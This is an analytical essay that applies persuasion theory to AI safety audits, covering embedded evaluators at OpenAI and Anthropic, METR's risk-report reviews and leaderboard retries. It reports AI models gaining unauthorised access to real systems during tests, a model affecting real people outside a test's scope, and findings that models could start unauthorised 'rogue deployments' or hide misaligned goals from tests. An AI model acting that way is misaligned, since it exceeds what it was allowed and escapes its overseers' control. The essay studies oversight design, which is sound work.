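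Auditors may also withhold reports because their standards differ. Suppose two auditors care about the panel's decision, but one approves at 50 percent confidence and the other only at 90. The strict auditor has a report that would leave both 70 percent confident. Sharing it would lead the other auditor to approve, which the strict auditor thinks is wrong, so it withholds the report. The voting rule also affects these incentives. Mathis (2011) discusses a model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which unanimity is worse than other rules at getting committee members to share everything, and extends it to members who can show verifiable evidence. This may not matter much for a panel whose evidence all comes from the developer, since private messages gain the developer nothing under unanimity.

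Taneva and Mathevet also examine what a sender can achieve when people pass on information only if it suits them. In their "delegated hierarchy", the sender informs one person, who acts on the information and passes part of it to the next person, and so on down a fixed order. Anyone in the chain could lie to those below, so the arrangement works only if nobody can gain by changing their action, the message they pass on, or both. Further conversation then makes no difference, because people lower down have nothing new to tell those above, who are already content with what the people below will do.

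This requirement can reduce the sender's payoff only slightly. In an example with three workers whose efforts reinforce one another, a manager who wants as much total effort as possible can get 1.47 units with unrestricted private messages, 1.40 with a delegated hierarchy and 1.11 with public information. When workers choose between only two levels of effort, a hierarchy can match the unrestricted optimum if their efforts reinforce one another strongly enough and the manager values coordination as well as effort.

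An approval quota doesn't reward coordination in that way, and in a hierarchy of three auditors each dominates everyone below it, so the developer gets only 2/3. Auditors who care only about their own verdicts would be willing to pass the evidence down truthfully, but they gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

### Rules that allow sharing without announcing it

An audit rule could let evaluators compare evidence whenever they like, without telling the developer. They wouldn't have to do it every time. In the running example, the developer gives up on private messages once it believes the chance of full sharing is above one in three.

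However, the rule can't reduce the share of models a well-informed developer gets cleared below 2/3, because the developer can always use the public policy. Auditors can get the share lower only if the developer underestimates the chance that they share results. Suppose it puts that chance at 10 percent when it is 50. It sticks with the private policy, gets 7/12 of its models cleared, and the panel is right three times in four. A developer with a long record of audits would notice and adjust, but one that releases a few models a year might take much longer.

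The one-in-three figure also assumes that the developer loses only the clearance when auditors discover that they received different messages. Such a discovery might also damage the developer's reputation, even if it had disclosed its policy. If each discovery harmed the developer as much as losing four clearances, it would abandon the private policy at a risk of only one in 15.

The rule would be weaker if the developer could predict who will talk to whom. The developer can give up on persuading a known liaison, as in the panel of nine, and in some networks it even benefits from a predictable extra link. It would find it harder to plan around a rule that lets any evaluator approach any other.

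Permission to share may achieve little on its own if auditors have reasons to keep quiet. A developer that expects no one to share can keep using the private policy and get its 5/6. Instead of relying on auditors to share, a regulator could randomly select audits for full sharing after the developer has sent its evidence. If it selected 40 percent of audits, the developer would do best to send all three auditors the same evidence in every audit. Because the selection would not depend on the evidence, an auditor could infer nothing from a colleague's silence.

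## Who sees what in today's AI audits?

The AI audits of 2026 have observation networks but no voting quota. Outside evaluators read a developer's evidence and report on it, but none of the published terms gives them a vote on release. Evaluators of the same company often see different evidence. The public sees less than the evaluators do, because developers can usually ask for redactions before a report comes out.

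### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. Each assesses a different subject and sees different evidence. The details below come from Transluce's announcement and from OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

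| Assessor | What it assesses | What it can examine | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Model internals | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
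| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | A board committee in full, the public in part |

(Checkpoints are saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.)

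The network consists of four auditors with partly overlapping files and no announced links between them. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all read transcripts or test results, but as far as the published scopes show, each also gets something the others don't. If so, no auditor information-dominates another, and by Babichenko and colleagues' theorem the arrangement is as good for the developer as fully private messages. If OpenAI needed approval from three of the four, and all of them were judging the same question with the prior and threshold of the running example, OpenAI's value would be 7/9. It would fall to 2/3 if any one auditor could read everything the others read.

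The four are judging different questions, as OpenAI intends. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company expects several assessors to take different parts of a *safety case*, according to their expertise. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. The assessors are therefore closer to Bardhi and Guo's regulators, who each look after a separate aspect of a project.

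The parts depend on one another, though. One claim Apollo Research will assess is that strong evaluations do not bring out attempts at subversion. Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's evaluations capture such behaviour. If Transluce concludes that they capture it poorly, a clean result from the same evaluations should reassure Apollo Research much less. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed, which bears on Apollo Research's work in the same way.

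It is unclear whether the assessors may tell each other any of this before they publish. Transluce sets out its terms in some detail and mentions no right to discuss non-public evidence with the other three, but it can publish its conclusions. Its six weeks start in early December and end in January 2027, while Apollo Research's four months run until at least mid-March. Apollo Research may therefore be able to read Transluce's report before finishing its own. This would create a one-way link from Transluce to Apollo Research that carries conclusions and some of the evidence, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

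The board committee that gets Transluce's unredacted findings could matter more than links between assessors. If it received all four reports unredacted and could hold back a release, it would limit OpenAI as much as the regulator who reads the whole tally does.

### Control over what the assessors can find

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves individual staff members. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

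Critics have focused on conversations with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

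Von Arx's complaint fits the theory well. An employee who mentions a missing file or an abandoned test is like the unexpected witness in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. Pre-approved contacts and a ban on reading Slack both make such accidental disclosures rarer, whatever OpenAI's reasons for these restrictions.

Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part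 of the agreement. The right gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, because readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal. Those conclusions can't be very firm, since a company might refuse to confirm a statement for ordinary commercial reasons.

Both pilots have fixed terms. A developer facing a six-week visit can predict which models and records the visitors will have time to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

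### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic also pledged to embed evaluators in September 2026, and its arrangement appears to give one of them a much larger share of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. But it cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

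Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can watch models develop during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees.

An evaluator with that much access would nearly be a hub. METR would see almost everything that Anthropic gives SecureBio, so it would dominate SecureBio even if the two never spoke. If Accenture's team had the same access, two auditors on the panel would have almost the same evidence. Either condition would be enough to limit the developer to 2/3 in a three-auditor panel with a quota of two.

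However, access "comparable to an employee's" is a loose description. Employees of a large company don't all see the same things, and few see everything. If METR's team could read only the alignment team's files and Accenture's only the safeguards team's, neither would dominate the other. Anthropic noted in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

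Anthropic uses evaluators because it can't publish some of the relevant information, which may be useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic thus intends the public to know less than the evaluators, and the public's protection depends on what the evaluators are free to write.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

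METR's four 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside evaluator can do with private evidence. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR had already reviewed a pilot version in 2025, when Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts.

| Review | What METR used | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, private answers to questions | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak |
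| May: automation of research by Opus 4.6 | The report, other non-public material, its own tests | Risk is very low, but the report's evidence doesn't establish this |
| October: misalignment | The internal report only | Risk is probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
| November: automation of research | Private report and extensive other company data | Risk was low, but models may already have passed the early warning threshold |

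For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version of the risk report, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that these passages had little influence on its conclusions. Private correspondence with Anthropic mattered more. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers appear in neither version of the report.

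Those answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. METR had raised a significant objection about whether Anthropic's training environments rewarded models for seeking power. It downgraded the objection to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from its scans of those environments, though it also learned that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the environments. Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hiding suspicious side tasks than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

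In the theory's terms, these answers are messages to one auditor. An evaluator with only the public report would have kept objections that METR dropped and missed doubts that METR acquired. Nothing in the correspondence suggests that Anthropic was using this difference in information strategically. It also volunteered a flaw in its own experiment, which a developer that wanted only approval would have been unlikely to do. Still, two competent evaluators could have reached different conclusions because only one had asked the right question.

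METR reviewed two versions of the same Anthropic report. It sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version in March. The second review lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommends the first, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Without the first review, or the list of removed issues at the end of the second, a reader would see only the revised report's stronger argument and METR's milder criticism of it.

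The May review separates the evidence in Anthropic's report from everything else METR knew. If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. But METR had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it could automate a key area of research. That evidence persuaded METR to accept the conclusion.

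In October, the private evidence made Anthropic look worse than the public evidence did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring. METR couldn't share the examples, but it could tell readers that they made the monitoring look weaker.

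METR's publication rights also changed over the year. In March, Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. METR changed one passage of that review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic could still veto the October review, because METR had agreed to it before the embedded arrangement began, but Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

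In all four reviews, METR reads everything in the public report and more, so it dominates any member of the public who reads that report. The public receives METR's conclusion and part of the evidence. With only one auditor, the developer gets no more than the one-auditor value.

### What a redaction can hide

A redaction that doesn't change the conclusion can still mislead a reader who is stricter than the auditor. Suppose an auditor with a threshold of 1/2 gets one of three results for each of 300 models.

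| Result | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that the model is safe | Auditor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 10 | 90% | Approve |
| Adequate | 10 | 10 | 50% | Approve |
| Poor | 0 | 180 | 0 | Reject |

A reader who wants to be 80 percent sure that a model is safe would accept only the 100 models with strong results. If the developer redacts the results and leaves only the verdict, this reader knows that 100 of the 120 approved models, or 83 percent, are safe, and accepts all 120. The redaction gets the developer 20 more acceptances, half of them for unsafe models.

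Publishing only bare approvals can also backfire on the developer. A reader who wants to be 90 percent sure would accept the 100 strong results but none of the bare approvals, so a developer with good evidence and demanding readers has a reason to let the auditor publish more.

A published level of confidence would help both readers here, whereas a statement that the verdict depended on redacted evidence would not, because it would be true of strong and adequate results alike. METR partly does this in its March review by grading its agreement with 15 separate claims. It agrees with ten, mostly agrees with four, and is uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A strict reader can see from these grades where the argument is weakest without seeing the confidential evidence.

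### One evaluator and four companies

METR also examined several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR found that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's authorisation in pursuit of their own goals.

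METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR is at the centre of this network, with a separate link to each developer.

The theorems about observation networks assume one sender and several receivers, so they don't cover this arrangement. Each company faces a single auditor, but the auditor already has evidence that the company didn't choose. Suppose that what METR learned from three companies lowered its confidence in a fourth company's model from 1/3 to 1/4 before it reviewed anything from the fourth company. With an approval threshold of 1/2, the fourth company's best policy would win approval half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Reassuring evidence from the other companies would raise its chance of approval.

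Comparing companies also makes gaps easier to notice. If three companies hand over their monitoring records and the fourth offers only a summary, METR can ask why. An evaluator who had seen only the fourth company might assume a summary was normal.

METR can compare all four companies, but the public can compare only what each company agreed to release.

### Several testers of one model

Before the embedded programmes, developers usually gave a new model to several outside testers with different specialisms. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs to test its o3 model. It gave them early versions of the model as well as the final candidates for launch, and reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a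 new model.

This network is a star with the developer in the middle. Testers send their findings to OpenAI, and they and the public can read about the various testers' results in the system card. This is close to the case without sharing, except that the testers produce much of their own evidence, since OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The developer's influence therefore comes mainly from deciding which model versions the testers get and which findings it passes on.

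A more open exchange followed a UK government test that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this in August 2026. In October, it published a further, independent report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which the developer analysed all nine transcripts.

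Here the institute gave its evidence to Anthropic, and both published their interpretations, which readers could compare. Anthropic had no opportunity to design what the institute saw and could only interpret it.

### How companies respond to findings

A developer can learn about its own models by collecting evidence for an auditor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers separate cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

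A company that holds hundreds of millions of transcripts may not know what they contain, and so may be unable to plan who will learn what. This is a problem for the theory, in which the developer's message depends on the model's true state. Preparing a file for an outsider can also reveal problems to the company before the outsider reads it.

METR's draft review also led Anthropic to revise its sabotage report, which is why the second review is shorter. Some of the revisions added missing information or clarified the reasoning. These changes improved the report's argument but didn't make the model any safer.

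OpenAI's principles for assessors, as Constantin describes them, give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. A developer that uses this time to repair a fault makes an unsafe model safer. The theory leaves this out because it treats the model as fixed and covers only what people come to believe about it. A developer that repairs whatever its auditors find may deserve a higher approval rate than the theory allows.

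There is less evidence that reviews affect the decision to release. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 came too late to affect its release, since the model had been in public use for weeks by March. METR counted the absence of major incidents during those weeks as evidence in the model's favour. The November review covered models as they stood on July 15, and METR's finding that they might already have crossed an early warning threshold appeared 16 weeks later.

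The findings did reach other people who might act on them. According to NPR, a METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development worried others in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

### Does anything work like a quota?

These arrangements don't require a set number of favourable reports before a model is released, and unfavourable reports can't block release, however many there are. Taken literally, this means the quota is zero. The developer's value is then 1, whatever the links between evaluators in the observation network.

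People such as board members, regulators and customers use the reports to make their own decisions, so for them an evaluator is more like a test than a voter. A regulator who knows how the developer divided the evidence and reads all the reports together limits the developer to the one-auditor value, but someone who only counts favourable reports recreates the mechanical quota.

Counting favourable reports is particularly misleading when evaluators examine different claims. Suppose a safety case needs four independent claims to be true, and four assessors each report that their claim is 90 percent likely. All four reports are favourable, but the chance that every claim is true is only 66 percent. Such a safety case resembles a unanimity rule, because it fails if any one claim is false.

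Other safety cases offer several reasons for the same conclusion, any of which might be enough. This is more like a quota of one, the rule under which private messages help a developer most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed twice, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low mainly on the first ground, and had much less confidence in the other two. METR had the internal report on all three grounds, so it could see how much the conclusion depended on the first. If Anthropic had given each ground to a different evaluator, with separate evidence, a single mistaken approval could have been enough to support the conclusion.

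## Can a developer bind itself to a disclosure policy?

A developer can rarely prove that it followed the disclosure policy it announced, but it can sometimes do just as well without proof. The values of 2/3 and 5/6 assume that it follows its policy whatever the tests show. But half of all unsafe models fail under the best public policy, and a developer whose model fails would rather report a pass.

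### What is left without commitment

If auditors can't check the developer's claims, they ignore every reported pass and reject the model. The chance of clearance is then 0, whether the developer writes to the auditors together or separately.

If the auditors are more optimistic, with a prior of 40 percent, the private policy gets every model cleared, so the developer has nothing to gain by departing from it and doesn't need to commit to it.

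Evidence that auditors can verify works differently. Suppose the developer can hide a test result but can't forge one, and everyone knows the developer has a conclusive result. If the model is safe, the developer shows the result. An auditor who sees no result infers that it was bad and rejects the model. The panel clears the 1/3 of models that are safe and rejects the rest.

That conclusion depends on all unsafe models being alike. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows when a sender without commitment can still get its full-commitment result. In every state, the sender must do at least as well as it would if the receiver knew the truth. The result must also be deterministic, so that models of the same kind always get the same outcome. The 2/3 policy violates the second condition because it passes half of the unsafe models and fails the rest.

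But suppose each unsafe model has one of four equally common faults, A to D. The developer shows each auditor verifiable results for only two of these faults.

| Models out of 300 | Auditor 1 (results for A and D) | Auditor 2 (results for B and D) | Auditor 3 (results for C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safe | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| 50 with fault A | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
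| 50 with fault B | Approves | Rejects | Approves |
| 50 with fault C | Approves | Approves | Rejects |
| 50 with fault D | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Each auditor approves 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, so when it approves a model it is 50 percent confident that the model is safe. The panel clears 250 models, which achieves the full private value of 5/6. The developer can't produce a clean result for a fault the model has, and it gains nothing by hiding a clean one, so the policy doesn't depend on a promise the developer could break. This arrangement could look much like an ordinary division of labour among specialists. It fails if the auditors refuse to approve a model without results for all four faults.

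In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out that a company's silence is harder to interpret when it may have no evidence to disclose. The same uncertainty can help a developer if auditors would approve by default, but not in the running example, where auditors who know nothing reject. Suppose 180 of 300 models are safe, and developers have conclusive results for a third of the safe models and a third of the unsafe ones. They show proof for 60 safe models and say nothing about the other 240. Of those, 200 have no result and 40 have a bad one that the developers are hiding. Half of the 240 are safe, which is enough for the auditors to approve them all.

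### Choosing what to find out

A developer that already knows whether its model is safe gets a payoff of 1/3 when evidence is conclusive and verifiable, but one that doesn't know yet can do better by choosing which tests to run.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who runs tests in private and then chooses which results to disclose. The sender can't forge results, but the receiver doesn't know how many tests it could run. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has some response that is at least as bad for the sender as every response it would get under the full-commitment policy. Rejection is such a response for a developer that always wants approval.

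In the running example, the developer repeats a test as often as it can and shows the auditor a pass if it gets one. Safe models always pass. An auditor who knows about the repeats accepts a pass only on a harder test.

| Number of tests | Share of unsafe models that should pass each test | Share that pass at least once if the auditor accepts the usual 50 percent test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
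| 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 10 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 27 | 2.5% | Nearly 100% |

With the harder tests, the developer still has a pass to show for half of the unsafe models, and the developer's value is 2/3 in every row. Hidden testing therefore does no extra damage if the auditor allows for it. An auditor who believes the developer ran one test when it ran two approves 5/6 of models, and three in five of those are unsafe.

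The developer does lose value if it may be unable to run any test, because the auditor rejects untested models. If this happens with probability *z*, the developer's value falls to (1 − *z*) × 2/3. Arieli and Stewart show that a sender loses nothing from a small chance of having no test only if, in every state, its best policy sometimes leads to its least preferred action. Here, the auditor never rejects a safe model under the best policy, so any such chance lowers the developer's value. Their model has one receiver, so it doesn't show whether hidden tests could also deliver the private value of 5/6.

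### Retries on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of hidden testing in AI concerns quality rankings, not safety. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

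The researchers also submitted models themselves. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the organisers, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error on the two identical submissions overlap, so the difference could be noise. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain fades as new votes arrive. It also says that any company may test privately and that LMArena's policy has been public since March 2024.

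The objection about noise is correct, but the problem remains because a company that publishes its best score benefits from noise. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If they are 95 percent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical models would be roughly 20 points too high on average. That is enough to overtake several competitors but much less than the largest gain in the paper. The paper gives conflicting figures for that gain, with about 100 points from ten versions in a simulation in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Gains larger than about 20 points would have to come from real differences between versions, and LMArena regards finding a company's best version as part of its purpose.

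Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was that the leaderboard publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, but it hasn't done so. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, companies can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its score settles. But once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

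Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned this label only for models with more than ten versions in parallel testing. New votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, because a developer can't choose a version based on votes that haven't been cast yet. But they don't show how many versions the developer tried, or whether it picked the one best suited to this leaderboard.

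A safety auditor could copy the remedy by rerunning a test after the developer has chosen which result to show. That would catch a lucky pass, but not a model the developer selected because it suits the test.

### A policy that holds most of the time

Commitment can also be partial. In Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022), a sender commissions a report from an institution that may give way to pressure. With probability *c*, the institution carries out the announced policy. Otherwise the sender looks at the facts and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver sees the message but can't tell whether it came from the announced policy or was chosen freely by the sender.

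Suppose *c* is 0.8 and all three auditors see the same evidence about 300 models, 100 of them safe. The developer escapes its policy for 60 models and reports a pass for each, including 40 unsafe ones. The auditors will tolerate 100 unsafe passes in all, which leaves 60 for the other 160 unsafe models. The announced policy can therefore pass only 3/8 of those models instead of half. This stricter policy compensates for the developer's interference, and the developer still gets 200 models cleared.

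This works until *c* falls to 1/2. The developer then escapes its policy for 100 unsafe models, the most the auditors will tolerate, so the announced policy has to reveal the full truth. If *c* is any lower, even a fully accurate official test can't make a pass convincing, and the developer's value drops from 2/3 to 0. Safe models are no longer cleared either. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that in any problem where the sender benefits from commitment, a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility.

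Strict auditors lose trust more quickly. At a threshold of 0.9 they tolerate only one unsafe pass in 18, so the developer must keep to its policy at least 94 percent of the time.

With private messages, the result depends on what the developer does when its policy does not bind it. If it then sends all three auditors a favourable message, each unsafe model uses up three of the 300 wrongful approvals that the auditors will tolerate between them, for a total of 600(1 − *c*). The announced policy uses the rest at two per model.

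$$\text{unsafe models cleared} = 200(1-c)+\frac{300-600(1-c)}{2}=50+100c$$

Adding the 100 safe models and dividing by 300 gives a private value of 1/2 + *c*/3 for *c* between 1/2 and 1. The developer's gain from privacy falls from 1/6 at *c* = 1 to zero at *c* = 1/2. When *c* is below 1/2, the auditors reject every model.

However, an unsafe model needs only two approvals. If the developer sends just two favourable messages about each unsafe model, even when nothing binds it to do so, it wastes none and keeps its 5/6 until *c* falls to 1/4.

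| Chance that the policy holds (*c*) | Public value | Private value, if an unbound developer writes to all three | Private value, if it writes to only two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So weaker commitment can either remove the gain from privacy or make privacy the only approach that works. Lipnowski and colleagues let the sender choose the equilibrium it likes best, which would favour the last column. But the developer's restraint would fail if there were even a slight chance that an auditor would reject despite a favourable message, because an unbound developer would then write to all three as insurance. The auditors would expect this, and the formula 1/2 + *c*/3 would apply. That seems the likelier outcome with real auditors.

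In that case, the panel becomes more accurate as commitment weakens. It gets half of its decisions right at full commitment and two-thirds right at *c* = 1/2. Lipnowski and colleagues find a similar effect with a single receiver who has three options. In their example, a country's leader uses a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. The firm gains nothing from the report if the bank is fully independent. If the bank is independent with probability 2/3, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

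### The theory in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested a model of this kind with the same prior and threshold as the running example. They ran 24 sessions with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

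Each sender first announced a rule for what to report about each colour, then saw the ball and could revise their choice. The message followed the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the session, and otherwise followed the revised choice. Senders could lie in half of the sessions, while in the others they could withhold the colour but not misreport it. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis covers the last ten.

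The researchers measured how much senders revealed using the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if senders reveal nothing useful and 1 if they reveal everything.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Senders can only withhold: observed |
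|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment had opposite effects under the two rules, as the theory predicts. Senders who could lie became more informative, because they could now promise some honesty. Those who could only withhold information became less informative, because they could now promise to hold back some good news, so that silence no longer meant blue.

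Senders broke their promises if they could. When lying was allowed and a rule had an 80 percent chance of applying, the announced rules scored 0.43 for informativeness and the revised choices scored 0.02. Receivers anticipated this and responded strongly to the announced rule when it was certain to apply, but hardly at all when it had a 20 percent chance of applying.

The results departed most from the theory at full commitment, where the ban on lying should have made no difference. Senders revealed more than twice as much when they couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behaved as if they had no power to commit. These senders told the whole truth when they couldn't lie and said nothing useful when they could. AI companies have more practice and better advice than students, so they may not make the same mistake. Still,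 the finding gives auditors a reason to ask for transcripts and raw results, which are harder to misreport than a summary.

### Frameworks, contracts, test plans and law

Arieli and Stewart divide commitment into three parts: the receiver knows which tests the sender ran, sees all the results, and can trust that they are genuine. Each tool available to an AI developer provides some of this commitment.

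A published safety framework describes the dangers a company will test for and the results that would lead it to add safeguards or delay a release. It constrains the company's decisions more than its disclosures. It rarely specifies which evaluator will see which document, and the company can usually revise it.

Contracts can be much more precise about what an evaluator will see and what it may publish, as with METR's right to disclose redactions. But a confidential contract makes the developer's commitment credible only to those who have read it. The private policy that achieves 5/6 requires every auditor to know how the developer treats the other two, and they wouldn't learn this from separate confidential contracts.

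Registered test plans come closest to the commitment the theory requires. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that weren't registered before patients enrolled, partly to stop researchers from hiding bad results. If an AI developer registered its tests and then reported nothing for one of them, auditors could treat the missing result as a failure. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender who chooses a test publicly, and whose results can be verified, gets the same payoff as one who can fully commit to a disclosure policy.

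Registration therefore protects auditors from hidden retries, but it doesn't lower the share of models cleared below 2/3, because the developer can register a test that half of unsafe models pass. The choice of tests matters more than the promise to report them. If the auditors wrote the plan and chose conclusive tests, the panel would clear only safe models.

Law can make evidence more trustworthy by punishing lies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a ban on false statements does little about omissions. A developer that ran ten tests and truthfully reported only the one its model passed might not violate the ban. To address such omissions, a law would have to require developers to disclose every test they ran, or at least how many they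 ran.

### Checking the developer's record

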